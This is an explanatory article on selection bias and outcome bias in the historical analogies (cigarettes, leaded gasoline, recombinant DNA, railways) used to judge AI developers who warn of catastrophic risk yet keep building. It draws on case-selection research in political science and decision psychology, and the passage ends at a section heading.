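# Selection bias in the historical cases used to judge AI developers' conduct

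## How history is used to judge AI developers, and what selection bias is

Selection bias is an error in a conclusion that arises because the cases examined differ systematically from the cases the conclusion is about. A pollster who calls people at home at noon makes this error about voters, since most people with jobs are out. A historian who studies only industries that ended in scandal makes it about industries in general. The error matters in arguments about companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), because people on all sides pick a few earlier technologies, note how those turned out, and apply the result to AI. Cigarettes and leaded gasoline support a harsh verdict on AI developers, while railway panics and the fear that particle colliders would make black holes support a lenient one.

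People turn to history to judge AI developers because several heads of AI companies warn that the technology could do catastrophic harm, yet keep building it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is a clear example. In January 2026 he published a long essay on the ways AI could go wrong, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that his own company had built some of the world's most advanced language models. In September 2026 he called on the whole industry to slow down. In a passage quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their makers intend. In an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, the reporter asked whether Anthropic would therefore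 stop releasing more advanced models. He said no, but that each generation needed proper testing. He thought a complete ban would deprive the world of medical cures, and that other countries, including authoritarian ones, would build the technology anyway.

That same week Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but he would not estimate the probability of disaster because it depends on what companies and governments do next. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 10%. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI have publicly supported Amodei's call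 for a slower pace.

Observers read this conduct differently. Coxon sees it as a gamble with other people's lives. Yann LeCun, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, saw it as lobbying. After Anthropic publicised a cyberattack carried out with its own model, he accused such companies of scaring legislators into regulating open-source competitors out of existence (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). Nobody yet has the future evidence that would show whether the danger is as large as Amodei thinks, so both sides argue from the past.

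### Two habits of citation

In a *60 Minutes* interview that CBS broadcast in November 2025, Amodei himself warned that AI companies could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew of dangers and did not talk about them. He meant this as an argument for disclosure. In the same interview he called the development of AI "an experiment" and, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, described Anthropic as an attempt to put bumpers or guardrails on it. A critic can easily turn the comparison against him, since the cigarette companies were at fault for continuing to sell cigarettes as well as for their silence.

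The other habit is to list past fears that proved needless. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, began his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* with Prometheus and the old fear that inventions will destroy their inventors. He conceded that fire can burn down cities, but replied that it also made civilisation possible. LeCun made a similar argument in a 2023 Munk Debate, a public debate in Canada, where Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI threatens human existence. He said that Socrates thought writing would ruin people's memories, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press and the Ottoman Empire banned it, and that people once believed railway passengers could not breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. He also mentioned a website that collects old newspaper clippings of mistaken predictions about new technologies.

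Either side may be right about AI, but both choose their historical examples by how they turned out. Lists of concealed harms include cigarettes and opioids because they killed people, and lists of needless fears include writing, printing and railways because the people who feared them now look foolish. Asbestos could never appear on a list of needless fears, because the fear of it was justified. Nor could a list of concealed harms include a firm whose managers worried in private about a product that proved harmless. Prosecutors and journalists have no reason to open a firm's files over such a false alarm, meaning a feared danger that later evidence shows was absent or negligible.

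The lists also differ in who believed there was a danger, which affects what either can show about Amodei. Socrates did not invent writing, and in LeCun's telling the people who feared for railway passengers' lungs were outsiders, not the engineers. The cigarette companies, by contrast, knew their own product was dangerous. The puzzle about AI companies concerns a danger that the people doing the work believe is real, so LeCun's examples are weak evidence about it, even if they are all accurate.

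### Selection on the outcome

Choosing cases because of how they ended, for example by including only those in which harm occurred, is called selection on the outcome. It is one of the most common causes of selection bias, and both habits of citation involve it.

Suppose a researcher studies ten industries notorious for the harm they did and finds that in nine of them executives privately knew of the danger. This shows how often notorious industries had executives who knew of the danger. The question about AI developers is how often developers who privately thought their work dangerous, and carried on, did the harm they feared. The ten industries can't answer it, because they were chosen for having done harm, which excludes every developer whose fears proved unfounded. The true figure could be nine in ten or one in fifty, and the researcher would have found the same evidence in the ten industries.

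Lists of foolish fears are incomplete in a similar way. A hundred absurd predictions about new technologies might be 100 out of 120, in which case alarm deserves little respect, or 100 out of 10,000. Telling which requires knowing the population of cases, meaning all the cases a conclusion is meant to cover, whether or not anyone remembers them.

Political scientists have long made this mistake. In comparative politics, the study of how countries differ and why, researchers commonly explained an event by examining only a few places where it had happened. Statistics courses taught against this practice, called selection on the dependent variable, but researchers continued it. Barbara Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how it had misled them by retesting well-regarded arguments from her field on cases chosen without regard to the outcome.

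Her simplest example concerns economic growth. Scholars who wanted to know why some poor countries had grown so fast usually studied five successes: Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. In all five, the government tightly controlled organised labour during the years of fastest growth. Several scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. They argued, plausibly, that docile unions would attract foreign investors or keep wages low enough for a country to grow through exports.

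Geddes took the claim to cover all developing countries. She started with every developing country for which the World Bank had data, added Taiwan, and excluded, for stated reasons, rich oil exporters, countries with Communist governments, countries at civil war for more than a third of the period, and countries with under a million people. She measured growth using the Bank's figures for income per head between 1960 and 1982. No standard measure of labour repression existed, so she made her own from the US State Department's human rights reports. A country scored one if unions were free and strikes were legal and reasonably common, as in India or Jamaica. It scored four if unions were illegal or wholly under government control, or if violence against workers was very severe, as in Syria or in Chile between 1973 and 1979. South Korea and Brazil scored three.

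In the table below, R² is the share of the variation in growth between countries that the repression score accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

| Countries in Geddes's comparison | What the comparison appears to show |
|---|---|
| The five fast growers | All repressed labour and all grew fast, so repression looks like a cause |
| East Asia | More repression goes with faster growth; R² of 0.56 |
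| All developing countries, after the exclusions | The link vanishes and its slope turns slightly negative; R² of 0.07 |
| Only those at least as advanced as South Korea | No straight-line link; R² of 0.01 |

Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones. The scholars had assumed, without checking, that the countries they left out had freer unions and slower growth. They could not have tested this assumption with the five successes alone. Repression scores explain none of the differences in growth among those five, so a careless statistician would have concluded that repression has no effect, while the area specialists concluded that it explained the countries' success. Geddes thinks the sample supports neither conclusion, because it "simply contains too little information".

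The East Asian row shows how selection bias can arise unintentionally. Researchers may have chosen East Asian countries because they specialized in the region, without selecting for growth. But income per head grew by an average of 5.2% a year in East Asia over the period, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing by region amounted to choosing by growth. Comparing AI only with technologies that governments ended up regulating heavily, or only with well-known technologies, carries the same risk if harm led to the regulation or the fame.

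Geddes did not claim to have refuted the growth theory. Her test used two variables and a score she made herself, and she accepted that adding other factors might bring a link back. She also defended studying cases chosen for their outcome as a way to learn how something happens and to form hypotheses to test. The tobacco industry's history can likewise show a great deal about how a company comes to hide what it knows, but it can't show how often companies that fear their own products turn out to be right.

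Two more of Geddes's tests reveal errors that recur in arguments about AI. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had used the French, Russian and Chinese examples to explain social revolutions, and had named foreign military threat as one of the causes. Geddes looked at Latin American countries with the social structure that Skocpol's theory requires. She found seven cases in which a country lost a war, and either lost territory or was invaded, but had no revolution within twenty years. Two revolutions happened without any such defeat, and only one, in Bolivia, followed one. Geddes conceded that a different measure of threat might change these counts, but a study that selects only revolutions would leave out cases like the seven defeats that led to none.

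Geddes's remaining test concerned when a case study ends. The economist Albert Hirschman had argued that inflation in Chile would come under control as rival groups learned that their struggle over incomes was futile. His figures stopped in 1961, after the rate had fallen from 33% in 1959 to 5% and then risen to 10%. Geddes extended the series to 1972, and the improvement turned out to be a brief dip under one conservative government. Choosing where to end a history is also a way of selecting cases. AI is still developing, so a writer who declares today that the warnings about it were hollow, or that they came true, risks the same mistake.

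### Do AI debates neglect false alarms?

Many people who learn about selection bias go on to claim that participants in AI debates remember the disasters and forget the false alarms, so that history as usually cited makes developers look worse than they should. On this view, false alarms have a lower citation rate than disasters, where the citation rate is the chance that a case of a given kind is remembered and cited at all. This may be true, but it is a claim about what people write, so it needs evidence. Andreessen and LeCun do not fit it, since they cited almost nothing but false alarms.

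Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 English-language works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, found by searching academic databases, preprints and policy reports. They cover the early years of nuclear technology, strategy between rival powers, international agreements, and domestic safety rules. One lesson is that secrets leak. Another is that a rival will reject any scheme that locks in one country's lead, which is drawn from the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Hatz finds that such work is useful even where AI and nuclear weapons differ, because it provides a vocabulary for strategy, offers warnings from policies that failed, and makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss.

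All 43 pieces are about how to manage one technology whose danger is not in dispute. None of this is therefore evidence of how often fears come true. Amodei also uses nuclear history this way. In his September interview with CBS News, he named the arms agreements with the Soviet Union as a possible model for slowing AI, though he said his expectations were low.

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report, compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. He says he chose these four because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments or scientists had governed them, and because they differ enough to yield a range of lessons. That rule suits his purpose, but the resulting sample can't be used to measure citation rates, because it reflects any bias in which analogies people already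 use. His verdicts also concern governance. He treats the American attempt to restrict strong encryption as a cautionary tale because US software firms lost customers and weak "export-grade" encryption remained in products for years afterwards. A count of false alarms would instead have to establish whether officials were right to fear the spread of encryption.

Hatz and Vermeer did not set out to compare the numbers of harms and false alarms, and their work does not show which kind AI writers cite more. On this evidence, the premise that false alarms are under-cited is based on impression, as is the opposite view.

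A count would also be hard to interpret, as the most frequently cited biological case shows. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether and how to continue research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had feared, among other things, that altered microbes might spread cancer. Writers on AI often cite the meeting as a model of self-governance, but they seldom ask whether that fear was sound. Vermeer reports that the meeting and the voluntary pause before it are widely seen as a success in governing an uncertain risk. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, people "routinely" hold Asilomar up as the best example of scientists governing risky research responsibly. The article disputes this reputation on the ground that city councils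 and ordinary residents did much of the governing. One person could classify the meeting as a false alarm and another as an averted harm, a real danger that did not materialise because people took precautions. A tally of how often AI writers mention recombinant DNA would therefore reveal very little unless it also recorded what each writer used the case to prove.

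## Stating the question and deciding which cases count

Recombinant DNA is not the only case that people use to prove different things. Someone who compares AI developers with cigarette companies, which knew their product was dangerous and went on selling it, could be answering any of four questions:

1. How often does a believed danger, meaning one that the people doing the work themselves thought real at the time, prove real?
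2. What do people do when they believe in such a danger? They may stop, limit the work, disclose the danger, conceal it, or simply go on.
3. What does going on show about how strongly they believed?
4. Was going on justified by what they knew then?

Each question needs its own set of cases, and choosing cases by how they ended spoils the four answers in different ways.

Selection bias invalidates any estimate of how often believed dangers prove real, as the example of the ten notorious industries showed. That frequency is a base rate, the share of cases in the whole population that ended in a given way.

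Choosing cases by how they ended is less likely to distort findings about what believers do than findings about outcomes, but it still can, because what people do affects the outcome. Suppose 100 developers believe their work is dangerous. Fifty stop and fifty continue, and in each group the danger is real for 25. Only the 25 who continued with truly dangerous work cause harm. A historian who studies only those 25 may conclude that believers never stop, although half of them did.

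A developer's decision to keep building is evidence against a sincere belief that a catastrophe is coming only to the extent that believers keep building less often than unbelievers do. It would be proof, as some people take it to be, only if no believer kept building. If, among the same imaginary developers, unbelievers always keep building and believers do so half the time, an observer who starts at even odds that a developer believes should lower the chance to one in three on learning that the developer kept building. An observer who had studied only the 25 harmful cases would think that believers always keep building too, and would stay at even odds. Here, selecting cases by outcome makes developers look more sincere than the evidence warrants.

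Answering that question also requires cases of people who did not believe. In *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on case selection in political science, Collier and Mahoney (1996) warn that researchers who look only at cases where a suspected cause is present may mistake any trait the cases share for its effect. Evidence of belief must also come from sources such as dated letters or internal studies, because inferring belief from the conduct would make the argument circular. A developer who sincerely gives disaster a 10% chance may still go on building the technology if they think rivals will build it anyway.

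Whether continuing was justified is a judgement about a single decision, so a writer can get it wrong even with a perfect sample of cases. Knowing how the case ended distorts the writer's judgement.

### Outcome bias

Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decider knew at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested for it in five experiments. A bad result can be fair evidence of a bad decision when the judge does not know what the decider knew, so Baron and Hershey told participants everything relevant that the decider knew, including the odds, and varied only the outcome.

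In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, decisions that ended well scored 0.70 higher. Afterwards the researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, although they had rated the successes higher.

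The effect did not appear in 46% of the pairs, where students gave both versions the same rating, and the sample was tiny. But *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 online participants, again found that outcomes affect such ratings.

Baron and Hershey's other experiments tested possible explanations. With 41 new participants, they found some evidence that a good result makes the arguments for a decision seem more important, but only when a physician had made the choice, so this cannot be the whole cause. They then replaced medicine with bets, where nobody could suspect the decider of having hidden information. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated the choice to take the $200 higher when the gamble would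 have lost (15.1) than when it would have won (9.3). A developer who abandons a project can expect to be judged similarly, praised if a competitor's version later kills people and ridiculed if it turns out harmless.

In the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey told participants that the physician who chose the operation did not perform it, which ruled out surgical skill as an explanation. They also discarded ratings from people who thought outcomes should count. The outcome bias remained, and it also affected predictions of the physician's future competence.

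The last experiment gave each of 111 students only one ending, so that nobody could guess the purpose by comparing versions. Another student chose decks of cards for both themselves and the participant, and a red card would win each of them $20. In one condition the student picked a deck of unknown make-up first and an ordinary deck second. After two wins, 13 of the 29 participants became more willing to let the student choose again and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 less. Yet the student who lost had reasoned better, because leaving the unknown deck makes more sense after drawing a black card from it than after drawing a red one.

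A harmless outcome does not excuse a reckless decision. Suppose a developer's project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Nine times out of ten there will be no catastrophe, but if the risk was too high to impose on other people, it was too high every time. Likewise, a harmful outcome does not prove recklessness, because a careful person who accepts a small and worthwhile risk will sometimes be unlucky.

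Outcomes still have two legitimate uses. When decision-makers have a motive to hide what they knew, Baron and Hershey accept that people may have little else to go on, so great harm is a fair reason to examine a company's files. Once investigators can read the files, the outcome adds little to a judgment of the decision. People can also use outcomes to estimate the odds in similar situations, as they can learn about an unknown deck by drawing a card. A harmless outcome can be evidence of how often suspected dangers prove real, but it doesn't clear the person who took the risk.

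Baron and Hershey say that knowing about outcome bias is not enough to remove it, and suggest re-analysing a bad outcome from the decision-maker's position at the time. For a technology company, this means writing down the date of the decision, the evidence available, the odds its leaders gave, who would bear the harm, and what alternatives they had. A reviewer should do the same for cases that turned out to be harmless.

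### Deciding which cases belong

A case belongs in the population for judging AI developers if the makers of the technology believed it was dangerous while they could still act on that belief. The researcher then records whether they continued the work. "Makers" must mean people with the power to stop or change the work. If a junior chemist raised an alarm and was ignored, that is evidence about the firm, but it does not show that the firm's leaders believed in the danger.

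The date of the belief matters just as much. If a company sells a product for twenty years, learns of a danger, and sells it for another twenty, only the later period is a case of continuing despite a believed danger. A belief that managers formed after the harm became public does not count for earlier decisions. Before looking at how any case ended, the researcher should also decide how strong a belief must be to count. A threshold of "thought the danger likely enough to investigate" will admit many more cases than "expected disaster".

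The population must then include both people who stopped and people who went on, at least when the question is how often believed dangers prove real or what people do when they believe in one. Collier and Mahoney use the idea of a contrast space, the range of alternatives that makes a result worth explaining, to show why. High economic growth is puzzling only compared with low growth, so a study of its causes must also include slow-growing economies. Likewise, going on despite a believed danger is puzzling only compared with stopping.

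A wider population is not always better, since the same causes may not operate throughout it. A dispute about whether a sample is biased can therefore turn out to be about scope. Collier and Mahoney objected on these grounds to Geddes's retests of other scholars' theories, discussed above. Geddes had tested Theda Skocpol's account of revolutions on Latin American countries, but Skocpol had limited it to wealthy agrarian states that had never been colonies, and none of the Latin American countries fits that description. Collier and Mahoney also doubted Geddes's result on labour repression and growth. They tentatively suggested that a substantial positive link between the two would return if three East Asian countries that seemed to be missing were restored to the comparison of more advanced countries and Chile, Argentina and Uruguay were reclassified.

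Writers who judge AI developers by historical cases have to decide which cases count. They might include only technologies whose feared harm would fall on people who never agreed to the risk, which would keep secondhand cigarette smoke and exclude mountaineering equipment. Any such limit is open to challenge, but it has to rest on a reason other than how the cases turned out.

The table below sorts cases by what the makers believed, what they did and how the case ended. A case is undecided if the evidence does not yet show whether the danger was real. The placements are provisional because each depends on who knew what and when.

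| Makers' belief and conduct | Harm followed | No harm, danger absent (false alarm) | No harm, precautions worked (averted harm) | Undecided case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed, went on as before | Cigarettes, leaded gasoline | No usual example | Possible only if other people took the precautions | AI developers, as their harshest critics see them |
| Believed, went on with limits or after a pause | No usual example | Recombinant DNA, on one reading | Recombinant DNA, on another reading | AI developers, as Amodei describes Anthropic |
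| Believed, stopped | Possible only if other people carried on the work | No usual example | No usual example | Likely whenever nobody else carried on the work |
| Did not believe, though outsiders did, and went on | No usual example | Railways, particle colliders | No usual example | No usual example |

Most of the usual examples sit in two cells, at the top left and in the bottom row. These differ in both the makers' belief and the outcome, so comparing them can't show whether the belief was a sign of real danger. The most helpful cell would contain makers who believed there was a danger, went on as before, and turned out to be wrong. The usual lists include no such makers, though history may contain some.

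Cases in the row for makers who stopped tend to remain undecided unless a competitor goes ahead, because stopping usually prevents anyone from finding out whether the danger was real. The researcher should keep these cases and mark them as undecided, since dropping them would bias the record of what believers do and guessing their outcomes would bias the base rate. Amodei's company should also be marked as undecided, whichever row a reader puts it in.

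The table leaves out disclosure and concealment, which can accompany almost any of the conduct in it. A company can limit its work and hide the reason, or publish its fears and continue the work anyway. A fuller record would need a separate entry for what the makers told the public.

### What cases of harm alone can show

Collier and Mahoney quote a widely used textbook by King, Keohane and Verba, which advises researchers not to study only cases with the same outcome because "nothing whatsoever can be learned" from them about causes. Collier and Mahoney think this goes too far, and they defend three uses of such cases. Researchers can rule out a factor as necessary for a type of harm if it is missing from some of the harmful cases. Close study of a few cases can uncover causes that nobody had thought of. Researchers can also reason about what would have happened had the makers acted differently.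 When little is known about a kind of event, studying one or two cases thoroughly may teach more than a wide survey, because researchers don't yet know what to measure.

Collier and Mahoney warn, though, that tracing events within a case, such as by reading one cigarette company's memos, does not remove selection bias. Extreme outcomes often have unusual combinations of causes, and a researcher who finds one in the worst cases may overestimate how much it matters elsewhere.

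Harm cases can also test claims about necessary conditions. *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados* (Dion 2011), the Portuguese translation of an article first published in 1998, explains the logic. A condition is necessary if the result never happens without it, and sufficient if the result always follows from it. For example, the claim that a social revolution can happen only when the state is in crisis can be tested by collecting revolutions and looking for one without a crisis. A state crisis that led to no revolution, such as the one Dion supposes for the United States in 1876, is irrelevant to this claim. It would refute the different claim that a crisis always brings revolution, but a collection made up only of revolutions could not include it.

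Dion applies this to Geddes's retest of Skocpol. If Skocpol meant that military defeat always brings revolution, the lost wars without a revolution refute her. If she meant that revolution requires military defeat, the cases that matter are the two revolutions without one, in Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979. A looser measure of foreign threat might cover both, but according to Geddes it would also add dozens of threatened countries that had no revolution. Those countries would weaken the claim that threat is sufficient for revolution, but not the claim that it is necessary.

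Two claims relevant to AI are easy to confuse. The first is that companies that believe in a danger do great harm only when outsiders can't see their evidence. This is a claim about a necessary condition, and a list of harms can test it, because one disaster at such a company whose evidence was open to outsiders would refute it. The second is that companies that believe in a danger and continue anyway will do great harm. This is a claim about a sufficient condition, and a list of harms can't test it, because any counterexample would be a company that did no great harm, which the list leaves out.

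Even a necessary condition that passes the test may be trivial. For example, every company on a list of harms employed accountants. To learn whether secrecy matters more than employing accountants, a researcher must find out how common secrecy is among companies that did no harm. Most claims about companies are also looser than "harm never happens without secrecy". If secrecy only makes harm more likely, the researcher has to compare the rate of harm with and without it. *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004) makes this point about Skocpol's theory of revolution. Geddes's data support the theory if it holds only that foreign threat raises the chance of revolution, but Skocpol's own study did not supply the figures for that comparison.

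### Rules for choosing cases

Researchers who can study only a few cases have better ways to choose them than picking the famous ones. Seawright and Gerring's *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* (2008) describes seven, all of which require some knowledge of the wider population of cases. The right-hand column applies them to developers.

| Method | What the researcher picks | Example for developers |
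|---|---|---|
| Typical | A case that fits a known pattern well | A company whose conduct and ending match what most worried companies did and met |
| Diverse | Cases that cover the full range | One case from each filled cell of the table above |
| Extreme | A case with an unusually high or low value | The deadliest product |
| Deviant | A case that breaks the pattern | A company that ignored a warning which usually comes true, and did no harm |
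| Influential | A case with a large effect on the overall result | A company whose removal would change the conclusion |
| Most similar | Cases alike except in the suspected cause | Two makers of one product, of which only one stopped |
| Most different | Cases alike only in the suspected cause and the result | A drug company and a mine that both hid a danger and both did harm |

How well a rule for choosing cases works depends on what the researcher wants to learn. Plümper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019), in *Case selection and causal inferences in qualitative comparative research*, tested eleven rules for choosing two cases to estimate the effect of a cause. They simulated populations in which each result was the sum of the cause under study, one other influence and random noise, and the true effect of the cause was 1. For each rule, they estimated the effect by dividing the difference in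 results between the two chosen cases by the difference in the cause. They repeated this for 1,000 samples and measured the typical error.

With 100 cases to choose from, choosing a pair that differed as much as possible in the cause and as little as possible in the other influence gave a typical error of 0.36. Considering only the cause gave 0.41. Choosing the two cases with the most different results gave 12.8, and choosing at random gave 17.3, but in another run with the same settings these two figures were 7.2 and 7.3, so their order means little. Both of these methods often select two cases that barely differ in the cause, and dividing by that small difference produces extreme estimates. Considering the result as well as the cause raised the error from 0.41 to about 2.

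This supports a most-similar comparison. To learn what difference stopping makes, a researcher should find two companies that feared the same danger, at about the same time and under similar laws, where one stopped and the other did not, and should look at the outcomes only after choosing the companies. However, the best rules became about half as accurate when the other influence was closely correlated with the cause, and a similar loss is likely if, for example, companies stop mainly when the law is strict. The error of the better rules also roughly doubled when the result was a yes or no, so it is better to record how many people a product hurt, and how badly, than just whether it did harm.

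A pair of cases, however well matched, can't show how often believed dangers prove real. Random selection is the natural method for that, but it needs many cases. Seawright and Gerring had a computer draw 500 random samples from a population whose true average was 0.5. The averages of samples of 1,000 cases typically missed the true average by about 0.009, and those of samples of five by about 0.128. The small samples were right on average, but any one of them could be badly off. The same is true of five historical technologies chosen at random, so researchers need to estimate the base rate from as complete a list as they can make.

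## Four much-cited cases described by the same questions

Anyone compiling such a list has to describe every case in the same way. People usually talk about the companies' secret memos when they discuss cigarettes, and about how odd the fear was when they discuss particle colliders, so the audience learns what tobacco executives thought in private but not what the physicists thought. Asking the same five questions about each case corrects this. Who believed in the danger, and how strongly? When did they come to believe in it, relative to the start of the work? What did they do? How did it end? How do we know what they believed?

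### Cigarettes

Companies had sold cigarettes in huge numbers for decades before anyone had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1950 researchers in the United States and Britain published large studies showing that lung cancer patients were more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily. In December 1953 Ernst Wynder and colleagues reported that 44% of mice developed cancer after the researchers painted cigarette tar on their skin.

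That month the heads of the largest American cigarette companies, except Liggett & Myers, met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed on a joint public relations campaign. In January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote that they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and promised to pay for research into the question.

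Internal papers that came out decades later show what some people in the industry thought. In February 1953, ten months before the meeting, Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research for the company and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. When the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton interviewed the companies' research directors that December, one remarked on what a company could do to its competitors if it were first with a cancer-free cigarette. In 1958 three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured North America to meet people working on smoking and health, and reported that all but one of them believed smoking causes lung cancer. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson, wrote that his company was in the business of selling nicotine, which he called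 an addictive drug.

The papers support the claim that by the late 1950s most of the scientists around the industry were convinced that cigarettes caused cancer, and that the companies' leaders kept disputing the evidence in public while selling cigarettes. They do not prove that every man at the Plaza Hotel believed it. Teague was a staff chemist with no power to stop sales, and an executive who does not want to know something can often avoid forming a view. American cigarette sales kept rising until the early 1980s. By the usual estimate, tobacco killed about 100 million people worldwide in the twentieth century.

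The case of tobacco companies continuing to sell cigarettes they believed were dangerous therefore starts in the 1950s. Their beliefs are unusually well documented. In 1994 somebody sent thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's papers to Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco, and American states' lawsuits over smokers' illnesses then forced the companies to release millions more.

### Leaded gasoline

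The makers of leaded gasoline received warnings before they had sold any. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer in General Motors' research laboratory, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous, and this compound also passes through the skin. Pierre du Pont, who then ran General Motors, wrote in a March 1922 letter that it was very poisonous if absorbed through the skin.

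That autumn a scientist at the US Public Health Service warned that the lead in exhaust could threaten public health, and in December the Surgeon General wrote to du Pont to ask whether there might be a hazard. Midgley replied that nobody had done any experiments, but that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect. Within weeks he had to stop work because lead had made him ill. Sales of leaded gasoline began in February 1923.

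The makers plainly believed that the concentrated liquid was dangerous to the workers who handled it. In October 1924 five men died at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey, and more than thirty others became seriously ill, many with hallucinations. Men had also died at plants in Ohio and at a DuPont works in New Jersey. The letters of 1922 show that the makers had also been warned of a danger to everyone who breathed exhaust, and that they had not tested whether the warning was right. The letters are not evidence that the makers privately believed it.

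New York City and several other places banned leaded gasoline after the Bayway deaths. In May 1925 the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation suspended sales, and the Surgeon General held a conference in Washington. Frank Howard, speaking for the company, called the additive a gift of God. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public noticed. Alice Hamilton, the leading American expert on industrial poisons, also opposed it.

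The conference left the decision to a committee of experts, who examined 252 men in two Ohio cities, some of them exposed to leaded gasoline at work. In January 1926 the committee reported that it had found no good grounds for a ban. It added that longer experience and wider use might reveal harm that developed more slowly. It also said the investigation should continue, but the government did not continue it. Sales resumed, and for about forty years much of the research on the subject came from Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, whose laboratory the industry paid for.

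Independent evidence came late. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that ordinary Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues found that children with more lead in their milk teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, as the United States took lead out of gasoline and other products.

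The makers of leaded gasoline stopped selling it for about a year and resumed under safety rules for handling the liquid additive. The earlier table now looks too simple in grouping them with cigarette makers, as companies that believed in a danger and went on as before. The danger they clearly believed in was to their workers, and a critic can fairly blame them for failing to look into the danger to the public. But their case is little evidence of whether makers who sincerely fear for the public tend to be right.

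### Recombinant DNA

The events of 1925 and 1926 resemble the widely admired Asilomar episode in recombinant DNA research. In both, the makers paused, experts met, and the work resumed under rules. So a pause and a conference are poor evidence of whether a danger is real.

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and his colleagues joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He planned to put the combination into live *E. coli*. His colleagues persuaded him to stop because the altered bacteria might escape and harm people, according to *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, a short history by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Biologists also feared that harmful bacteria might acquire genes for resisting antibiotics. *Issues in Science and Technology* notes that the equipment fitted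 on a laboratory bench in the middle of a city, so a leak could reach the neighbours.

The National Academy of Sciences set up a committee chaired by Berg. In 1974 the committee published an open letter in three leading journals, asking biologists to halt certain experiments voluntarily. Biologists complied, although some disagreed. At the Asilomar meeting in February 1975, the participants worked out how to match each kind of experiment to a level of containment.

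Accounts differ on what this meant for the pause. AI Impacts says that the participants let most of the research proceed under strict guidelines and ruled out experiments with highly dangerous organisms or toxic genes. Issues in Science and Technology says that they recommended extending the pause. The difference matters for recording whether the scientists stopped their work or only limited it, but it concerns only a short period. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made the recommendations conditions of its grants, and work went ahead within those limits.

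Some towns went further than the NIH. On the evening the agency announced its rules for recombinant DNA research, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on whether Harvard and MIT should do such research at all. A local review board met twice a week that autumn, and in February 1977 the city passed an ordinance stricter than the federal rules.

Meanwhile biologists tested the danger directly. In 1975 British bacteriologists reported that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in most of this research, survived for only a few days in the guts of volunteers who had swallowed it. Later in the decade Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into K-12 bacteria. They fed the bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, and the mice did not become infected. The NIH began to relax its rules in 1979 and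 continued to do so in the following years.

The mouse experiment came close to reproducing what had worried Berg's colleagues, tumour-virus DNA inside a gut bacterium. The evidence suggests that this fear was a false alarm. There is much less evidence about the experiments with dangerous organisms that the guidelines forbade. Researchers did not carry those out, so it is unknown whether the ban averted any harm.

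#### What Berg said afterwards

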